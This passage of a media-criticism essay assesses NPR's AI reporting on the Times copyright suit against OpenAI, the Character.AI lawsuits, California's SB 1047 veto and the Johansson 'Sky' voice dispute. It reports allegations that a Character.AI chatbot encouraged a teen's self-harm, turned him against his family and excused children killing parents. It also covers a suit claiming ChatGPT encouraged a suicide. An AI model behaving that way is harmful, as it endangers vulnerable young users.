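Allyn repeatedly reported two possible outcomes, billions of dollars in damages and the destruction of OpenAI's dataset or models. He attributed both to the Times's complaint and called destruction "pretty extreme" but possible.

The billions of dollars Allyn reported are a realistic possibility, but they depend on a legal question his reports don't mention, which is whether each article counts as a separate work. The Times now claims about 6 million articles. US law sets a normal minimum of $750 for each infringed work, which would come to roughly $4.5 billion. The maximum of $150,000 for willful infringement would produce an absurd total of about $900 billion. (Allyn called these payments "fines", but they go to the copyright owner.) The publishers want Stein to rule that each article is a separate work. If he counted each day's newspaper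 as one work instead, the Times would have about 35,000 works, and the minimum would fall to around $26 million. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts think it used only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works that all the publishers claim.

Destruction looks less likely. A judge would consider it only after finding that OpenAI had broken the law, and no judge has found that. The publishers' September motion focuses on liability and how to count damages. The federal government has also sided with OpenAI on fair use, warning in its brief that a wrong ruling would hold back creative and scientific progress and hurt American prosperity (United States, 2026). Stein doesn't have to agree, but he is unlikely to order the destruction of a product with more than a billion users when money could compensate the publishers.

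In early November 2026, nearly three years after the filing, the parties were still waiting for the judge's decision, and any trial would probably come in 2027. Allyn had told Kelly in January 2024 that the law would take some time to settle and that the Supreme Court would likely have to get involved.

### Character.AI and the Texas families

In December 2024 Allyn turned from copyright suits to one about harm to children. The parents of two young Texans had sued Character.AI, a company that lets users chat with invented characters, some modeled on celebrities or on roles such as a therapist or girlfriend. The full headline of *Lawsuit*, Michigan Public's copy of his December 10 article, includes the claim that a chatbot "hinted a kid should kill his parents over screen time limits".

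The parents say the service exposed a girl to sexualized content from the age of 9. They also allege that a chatbot wrote approvingly about self-harm to a 17-year-old boy, who then hurt himself, and that it convinced him his family didn't love him. When the boy complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents after years of abuse. It added, "I just have no hope for your parents".

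That message is appalling, but it isn't an instruction, and "hinted" is an interpretation. The headline starts with "Lawsuit", so readers can tell that the claim comes from one side, but the article's opening is less careful. Allyn states as fact that the app exposed the girl to sexual content and changed her behavior, and he doesn't explain that these are allegations until the fourth paragraph.

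Character.AI lets users rewrite a chatbot's messages, so a family could in principle have altered a conversation. Allyn sensibly addressed this doubt by explaining that the app labels edited messages and reporting the plaintiffs' lawyers' statement that none of the logs in the suit had been edited. The statement comes from only one side, but the company could check it against its own records. Unaltered logs would prove what the chatbot wrote, but not that it caused the boy's self-harm, which is much harder to show.

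Character.AI declined to discuss the suit but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive content less likely. Google, also a defendant, stressed that it was a separate company. Allyn added that Google had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology, which makes the two companies sound less separate.

The article is weaker where it moves beyond the lawsuit. Allyn cites a 40 percent rise in persistent sadness among high school students over a decade that ended in 2019, before Character.AI existed. He adds that "some researchers" think companion chatbots could make things worse but doesn't name any, so the figures seem to support the lawsuit more than they do.

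The same lawyers had already sued over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, and that case went further. In May 2025 the judge let most of it proceed, including claims against Google, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, by Tech Justice Law, describes the ruling from the side of the family, whom the group represents. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with families in several states, including Florida and Texas. A settlement proves neither the allegations nor the defense, so the public may never learn how a jury would have judged the logs.

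OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its formal answer that November, which like the complaint is one side's account, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused it.

### A veto in California

Regulation seems to be a smaller part of Allyn's AI reporting. His most substantial report on it is probably *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), which survives in Michigan Public's version. It covers SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Allyn explained that the bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and a "kill switch" in case a system went rogue.

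Allyn also wrote that the bill would have made companies liable for "harms caused by AI models", which is too broad because the bill was about catastrophes. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have enforced the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

This coverage is a better guide to the debate over catastrophic risk than Allyn's 2023 broadcasts, because he quoted people who gave reasons for their views. Hinton and dozens of current and former employees of AI companies warned that powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help them attack critical infrastructure. They thought companies could reasonably test for such dangers. The bill's co-author, state senator Scott Wiener, argued that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary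 promises. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when small, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom's objection is an odd reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the law should be wider, unless the large ones aren't very dangerous. Allyn reported the objection without comment. He also didn't mention Altman's May 2023 plea to Congress for regulation, which he had treated with suspicion at the time. OpenAI's lobbying against an actual safety bill was some of the best evidence for that suspicion, although the company said it would prefer federal rules. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

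Allyn ended the veto article by noting that the federal government had done nothing to protect people from AI's potential harms. Since then, much of the federal effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he contributed to an NPR story by Huo Jingnan, republished by Michigan Public, about an executive order against state AI laws. In the story, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the federal government could override such laws because it regulates interstate commerce. A critic of the order replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and that the Supreme Court had recently upheld California's rules on pork. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed letting the federal government override state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

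By September 2026 some people in the industry were discussing a slowdown. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that critics feared it would strengthen the leading labs just as others were trying to catch up. If only the leaders had to slow down, their rivals would gain time. The critics' fear makes more sense if the limits also stopped smaller companies from building models as powerful as those the leaders already have.

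## Original reporting on OpenAI: the Times negotiations and the disputed ChatGPT voice

Allyn (2023), in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl*, reported on August 16 that the newspaper's lawyers were exploring a suit against OpenAI, more than four months before the paper sued. The two sides had spent weeks negotiating a license under which OpenAI would pay to use Times stories in its AI tools, but the talks had become so contentious that the paper was considering legal action instead. David Folkenflik, who covers the media for NPR, contributed to the story. There were no court filings yet, so Allyn had to rely on people who knew about the talks.

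Allyn had two sources, both with "direct knowledge of the discussions". NPR withheld their names because they weren't authorized to speak publicly. OpenAI and the Times declined to comment. Allyn described his sourcing more clearly here than he did for listeners that November, when he was trying to explain Altman's firing, but he didn't reveal which side the two people were on. At least one was probably close to the Times, since Allyn described the newspaper's worries at some length and said almost nothing about how OpenAI saw the talks. Someone at the newspaper may have wanted OpenAI to take the possibility of a lawsuit seriously. That is a reason for caution about how bad the talks were, but not much of a reason to doubt that the lawyers were considering a suit.

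The Times sued on December 27, which bears out Allyn's main claim. In January, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the negotiations had seemed constructive as late as December 19 and that the suit came as a surprise. Allyn's and OpenAI's accounts could both be true, since talks that went badly in August might have recovered by December. But OpenAI can't have been new to the idea of a lawsuit, because NPR had asked it for comment in August.

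When the Times sued OpenAI, NPR described the August story as reporting that the paper was "threatening to take legal action". That was stronger than Allyn's report, in which sources said only that the paper was considering a suit.

The August article also described two fair use precedents. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a searchable library, partly because the library didn't substitute for the books. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose, since magazines paid to use both. Allyn wrote as though Warhol had been selling the image, but the ruling was about a license his foundation sold in 2016, decades after his death. OpenAI would want a judge to compare ChatGPT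 to Google's library, while the Times would want a comparison to the Warhol portrait. Daniel Gervais, a copyright scholar at Vanderbilt University, told Allyn, correctly, that copyright law would threaten AI companies for several years unless they negotiated a solution.

### The demonstration of GPT-4o

Allyn's best-known OpenAI scoop began with the launch of GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation with very little delay. OpenAI demonstrated it on May 13, 2024, and three days later Allyn played clips of the model on the radio in *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT*. A man named Rocky tells the assistant that he has an interview at OpenAI, and it jokes, "Sounds vaguely familiar." When he asks how he looks, it suggests running a hand through his hair.

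Many people thought of *Her*, a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Altman, who has called it his favorite film about AI, had encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on X on launch day. Allyn played a clip of Johansson in the film and remarked, "Sure does sound a lot like ChatGPT."

He also interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, who denied that the company had based the model on the film. According to the feature, she attributed "the voice similarity and even the flirtiness" to what users put in. The fuller quotations that Allyn published a few days later, in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), don't support the part about the voice. Murati was talking about the flirtatious banter when she said the model reacts to its user. When she discussed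 the resemblance, she said "I don't know about the voice" and added that she'd had to go and listen to Johansson's.

### Johansson's statement

Late on Sunday, May 19, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky, the voice in the demonstration, while it answered questions about how it had chosen ChatGPT's voices. The company said in a blog post that Sky was the natural voice of a different professional actress, whom it wouldn't name.

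Allyn had contacted Johansson's representatives to ask what she thought, and on May 20 he published her answer. She said that Altman had asked her the previous September to license her voice for ChatGPT, telling her it would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI. She declined. Two days before the launch he asked her to reconsider, and the product came out before they could talk. She wrote that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice so close to hers, and called for laws to protect people's likenesses. Her publicist told NPR that her lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it made Sky, which nobody had reported before.

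The next morning Steve Inskeep introduced Allyn as the reporter who "broke the story about Johansson speaking out". That credit is accurate but fairly narrow, since listeners had already noticed the resemblance and OpenAI had withdrawn the voice. The important news was that Altman had tried to hire Johansson, which makes it harder to believe the resemblance was accidental.

OpenAI soon confirmed that part of her account. On May 22 it updated its blog post, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), to include both approaches. According to the company, Altman spoke to Johansson on September 11, 2023, about becoming a sixth voice alongside Sky and the other four, and she declined a week later. He contacted her team again on May 10, 2024. Johansson agreed that he asked twice, but she remembered the first offer as a request to voice the whole system. Allyn wrote that Altman "had been courting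 the Hollywood star for months", which makes two approaches eight months apart sound like a sustained campaign.

Altman replied in a statement to NPR that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor "before any outreach to Ms. Johansson" and had never meant the voice to resemble hers. He apologized for not communicating better. On air, in *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant*, Allyn added that the other actress "of course, does sound like Scarlett Johansson", and that Altman hadn't mentioned this. Many listeners agreed, but the resemblance was only an impression at that point, and Allyn presented it as a fact.

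He was more careful about the lawyers' letters. He clarified on X that the lawyers were asking what had gone into the model to produce Sky, and that the letters were not cease-and-desist notices or the start of a lawsuit. Without that clarification, people could easily have thought that the actress had sued.

Johansson believed the letters had forced OpenAI to withdraw Sky, and Allyn told Inskeep the same. OpenAI says it had been talking to her team since May 15 and paused the voice out of respect for her concerns. The letters and those talks may well be the same exchanges.

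### What the Arizona State researchers measured

NPR then asked for a voice analysis, which news organizations seldom do in a dispute like this. The computer scientist Visar Berisha led the work at Arizona State University's speech lab, and Allyn reported the results on May 31 in *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). In the May 20 article, Allyn had already quoted Berisha on the risk that people might become attached to talking machines.

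The researchers compared recordings of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models that rate how similar two voices are. Such models generally turn each recording into a list of numbers describing how the speaker sounds, then calculate how far apart two lists are. The models rated Johansson's voice as more similar to Sky's than 98 percent of the other actresses' voices.

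About 2 percent of the 600 actresses in the sample, or roughly a dozen, sounded at least as much like Sky as Johansson did. This is a rough estimate because NPR gave rounded figures and didn't explain how the researchers combined the ratings from different models. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer to Sky than Johansson did, and neither seems to have made any accusation against OpenAI.

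The lab also found that Sky was slightly higher in pitch than Johansson and a little less breathy. Sky was more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. The researchers estimated the length of each speaker's vocal tract, the passage from the throat to the lips that shapes the voice, and got identical lengths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many women have vocal tracts of about the same length.

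Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". The result supports Johansson and the many listeners who heard a resemblance, but it can't show how the resemblance came about. OpenAI says that more than 400 actors auditioned. If half of them were women, and 2 percent of women who act sound as much like Johansson as Sky does, about four of the applicants would have been that similar. Four is only a rough guess, because the 2 percent comes from measurements of similarity to Sky, not to Johansson. A casting team could have picked one of those women without thinking of Johansson or because it secretly wanted a soundalike, and the lab's score would have been the same.

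The test is more informative about cloning. If OpenAI had built Sky from recordings of Johansson, she would probably have come first fairly consistently, but Hathaway and Russell often beat her. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports a second analysis, in which the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia found no evidence of a match between the two voices. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her voice, but he warned that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows whether it used her voice in training. DeepMedia's finding is compatible with Arizona State's, because two people can sound alike without software mistaking one for the other.

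Allyn reported early, in the fourth paragraph, that Johansson wasn't always the closest match, and he named Hathaway and Russell in the fifth. The headline and photo caption were less careful. NPR cited a "striking similarity" in the headline and wrote in the caption that the analysis "suggests she has a point". She did have a point about the sound of the voice, but she had also accused Altman of pursuing a voice like hers, and a comparison of recordings can't support that accusation.

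### The casting records

The Washington Post had published better evidence about OpenAI's intentions nine days earlier, in *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. Documents and recordings reviewed by the newspaper, and its interviews with people involved in the casting, indicated that OpenAI had hired Sky's actor months before Altman approached Johansson. The casting flier was for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, and it included no request for anyone like Johansson. The actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client.

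OpenAI supplied the documents, and the agent, who spoke anonymously, represents someone the company was paying. The recordings are stronger evidence. The Post's reporters listened to brief clips from the actor's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If they were right, OpenAI did not need Johansson's voice to make Sky sound as it did.

OpenAI's own timeline fits this account. The casting call went out on May 10, 2023, the actors recorded in June and July, and OpenAI released the voices in ChatGPT on September 25. Sky had therefore been available for nearly eight months when the demonstration made it famous. The change in May 2024 was mainly in how it spoke, with the laughter and teasing that reminded people of the film. OpenAI says the actors did additional work for GPT-4o, and casting records from 2023 can't show what the company asked for in that later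 work. The Post's evidence is stronger on the choice of actor than on the performance that caused the controversy.

Allyn covered all this in one sentence of his article on the voice analysis. He wrote that OpenAI "says" it hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson, and credited the Post with reporting it first. But Altman had already told NPR much the same thing on May 20. The Post had checked the claim against recordings and interviews. Allyn left that out, so his readers couldn't know that there was evidence for OpenAI's account beyond the company's own statements.

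Lawyers who spoke to the Post still saw a possible case for Johansson. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared her position to the singer Bette Midler's in the 1980s. Ford asked Midler to sing in its advertisements, she refused, and the company hired an impersonator. Midler won on appeal. Under that ruling, a company can break the law without using a recording of the person it imitates, so proof that another woman voiced Sky isn't a complete defense. But Ford hired its singer after Midler refused and told the singer to imitate her, while OpenAI seems to have chosen Sky's actor before Altman asked Johansson.

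Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would have to decide whether people could identify the voice as Johansson's. In his view, Altman's post and two approaches to Johansson weakened OpenAI's case. He asked why the company would contact her again days before the launch if it never meant Sky to sound like her. OpenAI says Altman wanted her as an additional voice, which is possible and would also explain why he asked her in September, when Sky was already finished. But it doesn't explain the post. Altman clearly wanted people to think of the film, though he may have been thinking more of the idea of a talking companion than of the sound of Johansson's voice.

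The Post's interviews also cast doubt on Murati's statement to Allyn that ChatGPT's flirtatious manner was "not preset" and depended on the user. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the Post that she and a film director had developed the assistant's personality long before the auditions. They had prepared a reply to the question "Will you be my girlfriend?" that gently turned the user down. The assistant does respond to its user, but people at OpenAI had made deliberate choices about how it does so.

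Those choices bear on the danger that Berisha raised in Allyn's first article. He thought a voice that seems sincere or concerned could deepen people's connection to a machine until it became addictive. Allyn gave this worry only a few lines at the end of the article, after the dispute over Johansson's likeness. He wrote it seven months before he covered the Texas families' suit against Character.AI, and Berisha offered no evidence that the harm had already occurred. Still, a voice designed to keep people talking could affect far more people than the use of a celebrity's likeness.

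### What OpenAI hasn't explained

In his article on the voice analysis, Allyn wrote that it was still unknown whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration. OpenAI says that Altman wasn't closely involved and left the decision to Murati. Jang also told the Post that Murati made the decision alone and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting.

Murati told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people compared Johansson's voice to Sky's. If so, she could hardly have chosen Sky for the resemblance. But it would also mean that Altman tried to hire Johansson for the project in September 2023 without Murati, who was in charge of the voices, listening to her. He may have acted on his own. Allyn interviewed Murati before Johansson's statement revealed Altman's offer, so he had no reason to ask her about it.

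Johansson doesn't appear to have sued, so no court has made OpenAI hand over its internal messages about Sky, as courts did with other company records in the Times and Musk cases. OpenAI has given dates for the casting and for Altman's two approaches to Johansson, but it hasn't released the recordings it used to build the voice or anything Altman wrote to his staff about how it should sound.
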